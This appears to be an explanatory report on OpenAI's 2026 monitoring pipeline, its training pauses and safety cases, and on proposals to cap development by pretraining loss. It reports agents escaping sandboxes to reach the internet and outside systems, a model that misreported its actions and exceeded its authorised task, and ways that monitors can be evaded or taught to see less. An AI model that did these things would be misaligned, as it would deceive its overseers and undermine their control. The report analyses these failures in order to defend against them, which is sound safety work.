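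The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.

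An example with invented numbers shows why the stages help. Suppose that ten of a million sessions are dangerous, and the detectors flag all ten along with 1 per cent of the harmless sessions, or about 10,000. If the investigators clear 99 per cent of those harmless sessions, staff receive about 110 alerts instead of 10,010. The investigators, which use more computing than the detectors, examine only about one session in a hundred. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a run that spends 1,000 hours of chip time producing outputs would need about 200 more for monitoring.

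OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have a target of 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the August rule, unresolved doubt triggers a stop. OpenAI's promises after the flattering version of GPT-4o had no such trigger. But the two targets together allow up to an hour between detection and the decision to pause, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 360 actions. The targets also don't apply to anything the detectors miss.

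### The pause of 20 September

On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. This time it let teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them escape and reach the live internet.

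OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, ending the 11-day pause. It announced this only on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The models now train without a live internet connection and practise browsing on stored copies of web pages instead (The Hans India, *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*).

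| Date | Reason for the pause | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Failures during employees' use of a long-running model | Employees' access | Limited access by 20 July |
| July | Agents under test reached outside systems | Inference in research clusters with code or internet tools | Case by case, with much Astra work still paused on 18 August |
| Announced 18 August | The July incident and Astra's possible Critical level | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
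| Announced 18 August | The same reasons | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| 20 September | A model in training gained internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October |

Pausing training prevents a model from changing further during a revision lag. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, and it kept learning while staff worked on a remedy. In September, OpenAI paused the models' training until the new safeguards were ready. The Thames planners cannot stop the sea from rising while they build a barrier.

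OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is limited because a route that takes some effort could still exist. The tests also used current models, and a later checkpoint from the same training run may be better at finding a route.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Eight days after the September incident, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the pause did not cover. It was meant to succeed GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, but it did worse than that model in tests of how well a model follows people's wishes.

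Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two problems with the model in an interview with the newspaper, which thezvi quotes. The model was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went beyond its authorised task, pushing ahead without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

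These faults are worse together. A user can undo the damage if she knows that an agent has exceeded its instructions, but if the agent also misreports its actions, she may not find out. Monitoring the actions directly would still work, since it doesn't depend on the agent's account.

Anyone who relied on the tests of GPT-6 Astra would have overestimated its successor within weeks, an easy mistake because people tend to assume that a higher version number means a better product. OpenAI avoided this by testing the new version and comparing it with the old one, as the FDA asks medical device makers to do. In May 2025 the company had promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, and it did so in this case.

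Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later versions of GPT-6 from it. This suggests the company thinks more training can correct the faults, though it could also introduce new ones.

### Safety cases for continuing a run

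On the day of the newspaper's report, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a reinforcement learning run should start or continue. They centre on the safety case, which aviation and nuclear power already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

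In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of those for aircraft will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines apply only to this training, not to the use of a model afterwards. OpenAI said it was putting them into practice and expected to change them.

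The argument for continuing a training run has to cover three things. The first is evidence of alignment, meaning that the model is learning to behave as its developers intend. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants people and AI agents to review the training data, and wants graders to penalise models that exploit faults in a task. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate that blocks further progress. Otherwise, good results could come from a model that behaves well only when tested.

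To test containment, developers should use checkpoints from the training run to attack their own sandboxes and every service the model can reach, including the store of web pages. They should first analyse whether doing this is safe. They should also keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter later, so that investigators can trust them.

Monitoring should have high recall, meaning it catches a large share of misbehaviour, even if it also raises false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. In August, OpenAI still relied on the people it paged to pause the run.

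Putting the layers together is harder than describing them. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 50 chance of attempting something harmful during a run, an attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past containment, and monitoring misses 1 in 20 of those. If the layers fail independently, the chance of an undetected escape is

*1/50 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 100,000*

But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If monitoring misses half of the attempts that get through, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000, although each layer may look as strong as before when tested separately. These figures are invented, and nobody has the records to estimate the real ones.

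### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and a monitor that reads it may find a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. OpenAI recommends against letting the automated grader read it too and take away points for bad intentions.

Suppose a model gets one point if its program passes a set of checks. An honest attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and tampering with the checks always works. A grader that reads the model's reasoning gives no points if it finds a plan to tamper.

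| What the model does | Average score if the grader sees only the result | Average score if the grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tampers and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

With the stricter grader, the model's best strategy is to cheat without stating its plans in its reasoning, and reinforcement learning could teach it to do so. The developer would see fewer bad intentions and might conclude that the problem had gone away.

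With the other grader, cheating still raises the model's score, but the model gains nothing by concealing it. The monitor can report the plan to cheat, and engineers can repair the checks so that tampering no longer works. This only helps if the monitor's findings stay out of the score. Even then, a developer who repeatedly discards checkpoints with suspicious reasoning and continues from those that look clean may select for concealment, though more slowly.

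### Dissent, vetoes and investigations

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), by 卜, gives the most detailed account of the procedure around a safety case. A colleague of the people who wrote the case must look for gaps in it and estimate the risk separately in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. They include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

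An invented run shows how these steps would fit together:

1. A team wants to spend two more weeks training a model on programming tasks. It writes a safety case based on tests from the previous checkpoint.
2. The dissent report points out that the model recognised a third of the honesty tests as tests. The team writes new ones and runs them again.
3. The head of safety refuses to approve the run until someone has tried to break into the store of web pages that the model uses. Engineers find a flaw there and repair it.
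4. The run continues. At three in the morning the monitor sends a high-priority alert, the engineer on duty sleeps through it, and the run pauses.
5. Investigators trace the alert to a fault in the sandbox. Four other runs rely on the same sandbox, so their safety cases no longer hold and OpenAI pauses them as well.

The last step matters most for a system that keeps changing. A safety case depends on assumptions, and OpenAI wants a plan ready to pause every affected run as soon as a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines one of them. Developers should also be able to roll a model back. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* ("OpenAI proposes guidelines for safe frontier AI training"), they should be able to find everything others have used a misaligned model for, such as writing training data or grading another model's answers, and remove the effects. This ability would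 have helped OpenAI remove mentions of goblins from its training data.

After a serious incident, OpenAI wants researchers to look for the cause by experiment, for example by repeating part of the training without one of its ingredients to see whether the bad behaviour still appears. OpenAI reported no such experiment for the goblins. Employees should be able to request the original records, and the company should tell affected outsiders quickly and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

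The people in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to take the work seriously, but it could also make them reluctant to report problems that reflect badly on them. The effect would depend largely on whether OpenAI rewards managers who stop their own runs.

### Research, internal use and public release

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, extends the company's account from training to the rest of a model's life cycle. It divides the life cycle into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

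| Stage | What the model can reach | Safeguards that carry most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' practical work, with wider access to the internet and company systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever people and organisations use it for | Alignment and system-level controls |

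During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model's good behaviour, so it restricts what the model can access. The model runs with few privileges inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the real one, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. These restrictions have to loosen once employees start using the model, because an assistant that can't open a code repository or send a Slack message is little use to a programmer. The company then depends more on the model's tendencies and on controls that stop it from leaking data or bypassing security.

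This order makes sense, but the second stage is delicate because alignment becomes more important just as the model gains access to valuable systems, and OpenAI's alignment tests are among its least certain. The long-running model's failures in July occurred in internal use, after it had passed the existing tests. OpenAI now monitors all internal use with tools, whereas its August rule covered only Astra.

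OpenAI has also made it faster to stop research work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a close call with an out-of-control model") describes a "Control Room" that can halt the work's outputs within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. For other alarms, people still need time to decide whether to stop the work, and the 35 seconds start only when they give the order.

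### What outsiders could verify

Nearly all of this depends on OpenAI's judgement of its own work. Everyone named as holding a veto is a senior manager at the company. thezvi supports letting many people stop a training run but would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power is not confined to one level of management. OpenAI replies that a committee of its foundation's board oversees its decisions and that auditors should have enough access to check a safety case. The November wording is looser, under which decisions only "may be reviewed" with the company's Safety Advisory Group.

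On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Readers of the October announcement therefore had to take OpenAI's word that the new defences worked and that training had resumed when it said.

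During the September pause, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers have since released new versions and published a record of the flaw. This public evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tested its defences seriously, though it can't show how many flaws the agents missed.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models during training and internal use. Depending on the assessment, their access can include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

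Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can report that OpenAI declined to do so. These terms would make it hard for OpenAI to suppress a bad result unnoticed, though readers might not learn what the result was.

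*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's 12 September promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the access of an employee. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and does not mention Altman's promise. The November programme is a first phase, so wider access could still follow.

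### Rules that follow incidents

OpenAI introduced its strictest rules after its agents had reached outside systems. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that the company treats reinforcement learning as a given and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks that before a company trains at all, it should have to guarantee that it will not interfere with anyone else's systems. thezvi would accept some interference if the damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic.

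In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI answered that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry.

OpenAI also argues, more generally, that nobody can write good rules without experience. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them repeatedly as they learn. The long-running model is good evidence for this view, because its failures were new to the company and appeared only when people used it. The argument is weaker for training without internet access. Virtual machines and network barriers existed before July, and OpenAI could have cut its training clusters off from the internet without waiting for an incident. Doing so meant that the models had to learn browsing from stored pages, but OpenAI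 could have foreseen that drawback too.

thezvi's other worry is that a safety case works by listing risks and answering each one, which leaves out the risks that nobody has thought of. A dissent report may add a few, but its writer knows much the same things as the team. OpenAI concedes the difficulty when it refers to the new complexity at each level of capability, and it treats the guidelines as a first version. thezvi considers them a great improvement if OpenAI carries them out in full, yet doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

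OpenAI could also adopt thezvi's proposal to count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for tactical reasons. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a company that counts only successes will on average record its first incident at the hundredth attempt. The change would take little extra work, because OpenAI's monitors already look for attempts to defeat safeguards, so it should have much of the data.

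Stricter rules also put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals keep training. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive harm from its September pause as a reason for common standards, under which a cautious developer would not lose ground. As a quicker remedy, thezvi suggested in September that Anthropic, which had the lead at the time, could reciprocate by quietly holding back its next large models until the end of the year, without making a public promise that might cause legal trouble.

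## Proposals to limit development by pretraining loss

Several companies would need a shared measure to pause development at the same point, one that all of them can calculate and that means much the same in every laboratory. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which researchers have long used to judge their own models. Anthropic's chief science officer replied twelve days later that a limit on loss alone could block a weaker model while allowing a stronger one.

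### What loss measures

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then score it on text that they kept out of its training. For each token that actually came next, they take the probability *p* that the model gave it. The loss is

*L = −average of ln(p)*

and the perplexity follows from it:

*perplexity = eᴸ*

A model with a loss of 1.9 has a perplexity of about 6.7, which means its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 6.7 equally likely tokens. If its loss falls to 1.8, its perplexity falls to about 6.0. OpenAI reports "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss.

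Loss changes smoothly because it reflects small gains, whereas most tests mark an answer right or wrong. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model fails if it gets any step wrong. A small rise in reliability per step, from 90 to 95 per cent, triples its test score from 12 to 36 per cent.

Developers can also measure loss early, at any checkpoint, before reinforcement learning starts and before anyone uses the model. They can estimate it before training by fitting a curve to the losses of small models and extrapolating to a run that needs hundreds of times as much computing. A company could therefore forecast when it will reach a limit and work back to the date when it must start on safeguards, as the Thames planners do with sea level.

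A forecast of the loss is little help in predicting which abilities will come with it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss.

### Pachocki's common limits

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. These losses are low partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

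| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Further major abilities, of a kind he can't predict |

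He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. He also wants developers to agree on how to test such models, and how to attack the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses one.

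Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* points out that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start. Suppose the companies chose a limit of 0.70, and the milestone was a monitor that catches 95 per cent of planted attempts at sabotage. A company that expected its next model to reach 0.69 could start the training run but would have to stop at 0.70 until its monitor passed.

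Pachocki thinks the proposal is urgent because AI progress in mathematics came suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and solutions began to arrive one after another when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. A limit on loss would apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done, so nobody would need to determine that amount.

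According to thezvi, OpenAI's curve shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The loss then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and further in a model that OpenAI had not released by November. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to automation. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured loss. thezvi doubts this but notes that the company used only a small amount of test text.

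Someone choosing indicators in December 2024 might have left loss out. That month, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports that the leading laboratories were disappointed with their latest large training runs. It also relayed a claim that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to improve a smaller one instead of releasing it. If that is right, a limit that covered only released models would not have applied to the model with the lower loss.

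### What Altman and Brockman left open

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, extended the idea to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable such a system may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people's abilities increase. The statement also asks developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold.

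Altman and Brockman consider perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds. It suits the second threshold much better than the first, because loss can rank models against each other, but no loss value marks the point where a model is twice or ten times as capable as a person. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the criteria to focus on monitorability, because OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable.

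The Greek outlet Infocom observes that the statement does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) had found similar gaps in Pachocki's essay, which does not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. Altman called the limits on superintelligence a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. He linked Pachocki's proposal to the September White House accord, a legally unenforceable agreement by AI companies to establish safety standards. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up could choose the missing figures, but someone outside the companies would still have to check the measurements.

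### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), welcoming Pachocki's figures and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. The curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three powerful internal models"). The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

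Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also has an advantage over compute as a trigger, since it falls when a developer finds a more efficient method. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, in many cases far fewer. A compute limit at that level would not have applied to those models, even though some were among the most capable in the world.

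His main objection is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative") gives the figures he used, which compare the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
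|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An industry limit of 0.89 on pretraining loss would have delayed GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also differed in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

Developers measure the pretrained model's loss before reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to use what it already knows, for instance by working through a problem at length and checking the result before it answers. Predicting the next token of an existing text doesn't test that skill. Pachocki concedes in his essay that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity.

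Outside evidence supports Kaplan. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in that period, so anyone relying on a loss limit would have had no warning of the acceleration. The timing alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration.

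Kaplan also expects companies to manipulate the loss figure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") reports his argument that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong, at almost no cost. For example, it might leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Pachocki anticipates this objection and argues that perplexity has remained reliable over time, since many research teams have worked hard to improve it and their models kept getting better. But those teams were trying to lower the loss, while a company under a limit would want its loss to look high, and nobody has tested how reliable the measure is under that incentive.

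Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company that could not improve its pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In Anthropic's automated tests, signs of misalignment fell as the pretrained models grew, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, so the larger ones may only appear better behaved.

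A measure of the pressures within reinforcement learning would help here. On 3 December, researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which offers a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during this training. The framework is a research method, and no company has proposed a limit based on it.

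### Using several measures

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as a measure and also track a model's overall capability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He supports embedded outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

Calling this a rebuttal of Pachocki overstates the disagreement, because Pachocki asked from the start for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". A rule could combine loss and capability scores by applying when either reaches its limit. With hypothetical limits of 0.89 for loss and 140 for capability, the rule would have applied to GPT-4.5 because of its loss and to o1 and o3 because of their capability scores, but not to GPT-4o. Loss would often give an earlier warning, since the capability score is available only after most of the training, but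 the score includes gains that loss does not measure.

The two men also agree on much of the monitoring problem. Kaplan accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. He still thinks developers can catch specific misconduct, such as an escape from a sandbox, if they strengthen separate monitoring models along with the models being monitored.

### Comparing values from different laboratories

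A shared limit of 0.70 would be unfair, and possibly useless, if 0.70 at one company meant something else at another. One reason it might is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose company A's tokens average four characters and its model has a loss of 1.8 per token, while company B's average five characters and its model has a loss of 2.1. Then

*A: 1.8 ÷ 4 = 0.45 per character*

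*B: 2.1 ÷ 5 = 0.42 per character*

B has the better model, although its loss per token is higher. The problem can also arise within one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published curve does not correct for the change.

Dividing by characters removes that difference but leaves others. A model best predicts the kind of text it trained on, so one trained heavily on code will do well on a test made of code. If every company tested on the same public text, some models would probably have seen it in training. OpenAI tests on its own private code, and outsiders cannot verify the results, as Infocom notes, citing TechCrunch. Pachocki believes laboratories can find a way to compare their models if they commit to transparency. For instance, an outside evaluator could keep a secret collection of text and run every company's model on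 it.

It is also unclear how far apart successive limits should be. No model can reach a loss of zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the remaining reducible loss, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.66 removes two-fifths. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this minimum. If he is right, limits at equal intervals would allow more and more progress between checks.

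### Amodei's speed limit

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep pace. The urgency became clearer in November, when the evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. As thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

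Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain how to interpret it.

On 30 November, a few hours before Altman and Brockman's statement, Amodei set out what a law should contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals:

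- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block an unsafe model
- outside evaluators with the access of an employee
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further

The wait would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one. Suppose three successive models take 120, 60 and 30 days to develop because each speeds up work on the next. Without a wait, the three take 210 days in total. With 90 days added to each, they take 480, and the last one takes 120 days instead of 30. Companies could still use older models for research during the wait, so the actual slowdown would be smaller.

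Anthropic has also, on its own initiative, postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

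### Critics of the slowdown

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the run begin, and the company decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The article accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its share sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But it notes that the company's new products arrived on schedule. It also objects to the 14-day rule, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

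Embedded evaluators could answer part of this criticism if they could see training schedules and publish what they found. Amodei also answers that only a law can ensure wide compliance. Anthropic is asking Congress to make every frontier developer wait four to six times as long as Anthropic now does voluntarily, an odd discrepancy that a law would remove.

Shared limits could restrict competition, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rivals and developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) would accept them. OpenAI says it wants competition to continue under common standards. A limit on loss would restrict the leading company first, while companies behind it could keep improving until they reached the limit too. It therefore threatens smaller rivals less than mandatory assessments, which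 may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, disputes his premise that good choices by developers can make the risks very small. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts they will be enough for superintelligence.

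ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a modest American slowdown would reduce the country's lead over China by less than many people assume, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods or otherwise follow closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Restricting computing or the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

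A fixed limit on loss is a harder case. If American companies stopped at a loss of 0.70 and needed two years to build a good enough monitor, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, but even a developer 14 months behind might have time to overtake the American companies.

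## When monitoring fails to keep up with change

A limit on pretraining loss works only if somebody notices in time that a model has reached it and can stop the run. A regulator's minimum score and a company's own safety test depend on the same two things. Monitoring can fail to keep up with a changing system in five ways.

| Condition | What goes wrong | What helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
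| Delay | The system changes further while people test, analyse and decide | Faster revision, or a freeze at the first bad result | Interrupted work, often for nothing |
| Rarity | There are too few tests to catch an uncommon failure | Large samples of realistic use | Computing, and access to private conversations |
| Unmeasured behaviour | Nobody chose an indicator for the thing that changed | Open-ended review | Time spent reading harmless records |
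| Response to measurement | The system behaves differently under test, or its reasoning reveals less | Tests built from real use, and monitors kept out of the training score | Engineering, and misconduct that training leaves uncorrected |
| No power to act | The people who see the problem can't stop it | Authority and a response agreed in advance | Stoppages, and a fallback that someone has to maintain |

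### Delay

Suppose a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests falls by *r* points a week, and harm begins once it has fallen by *D* points. The developer tests every *T* weeks, needs *d* weeks to analyse a result and *R* weeks to put a new safeguard in place. In the worst case, the fall is a hair short of the trigger on the day of a test, so the developer does nothing until the next test, *T* weeks later. Analysis and revision then take another *d + R* weeks. The refusal rate has been falling all this time, so the trigger must leave enough room:

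*trigger ≤ D − r × (T + d + R)*

This is only an illustration, since real drift is seldom so steady. With *D* at 10 points it gives the following results:

| Drift per week (r) | Weeks between tests (T) | Weeks of analysis (d) | Weeks of revision (R) | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 points |
| 2 points | 4 | 1 | 3 | None (−6) |
| 2 points | 2 | 1 | 3 | None (−2) |
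| 2 points | 4 | 1 | 1 | None (−2) |
| 2 points | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 points |

When the drift doubles, the developer has to test twice as often and also cut revision to one week, because neither change is enough alone. The fastest drift that any trigger can handle is *D ÷ (T + d + R)*, or 1.25 points a week in the first row. Even a developer who tested continuously could handle only 2.5 points a week if analysis and revision still took four weeks.

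Often nobody knows *r*. A developer can estimate it from two tests, but if each test has 100 questions and the model refuses about 98 of them, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. If the tests are four weeks apart, the estimated rate is uncertain by about 1 point a week, which is as large as the drift in the first row. The rate may also change. The simulated service agent in the 2025 experiments behaved steadily for 60 conversations before its safety collapsed.

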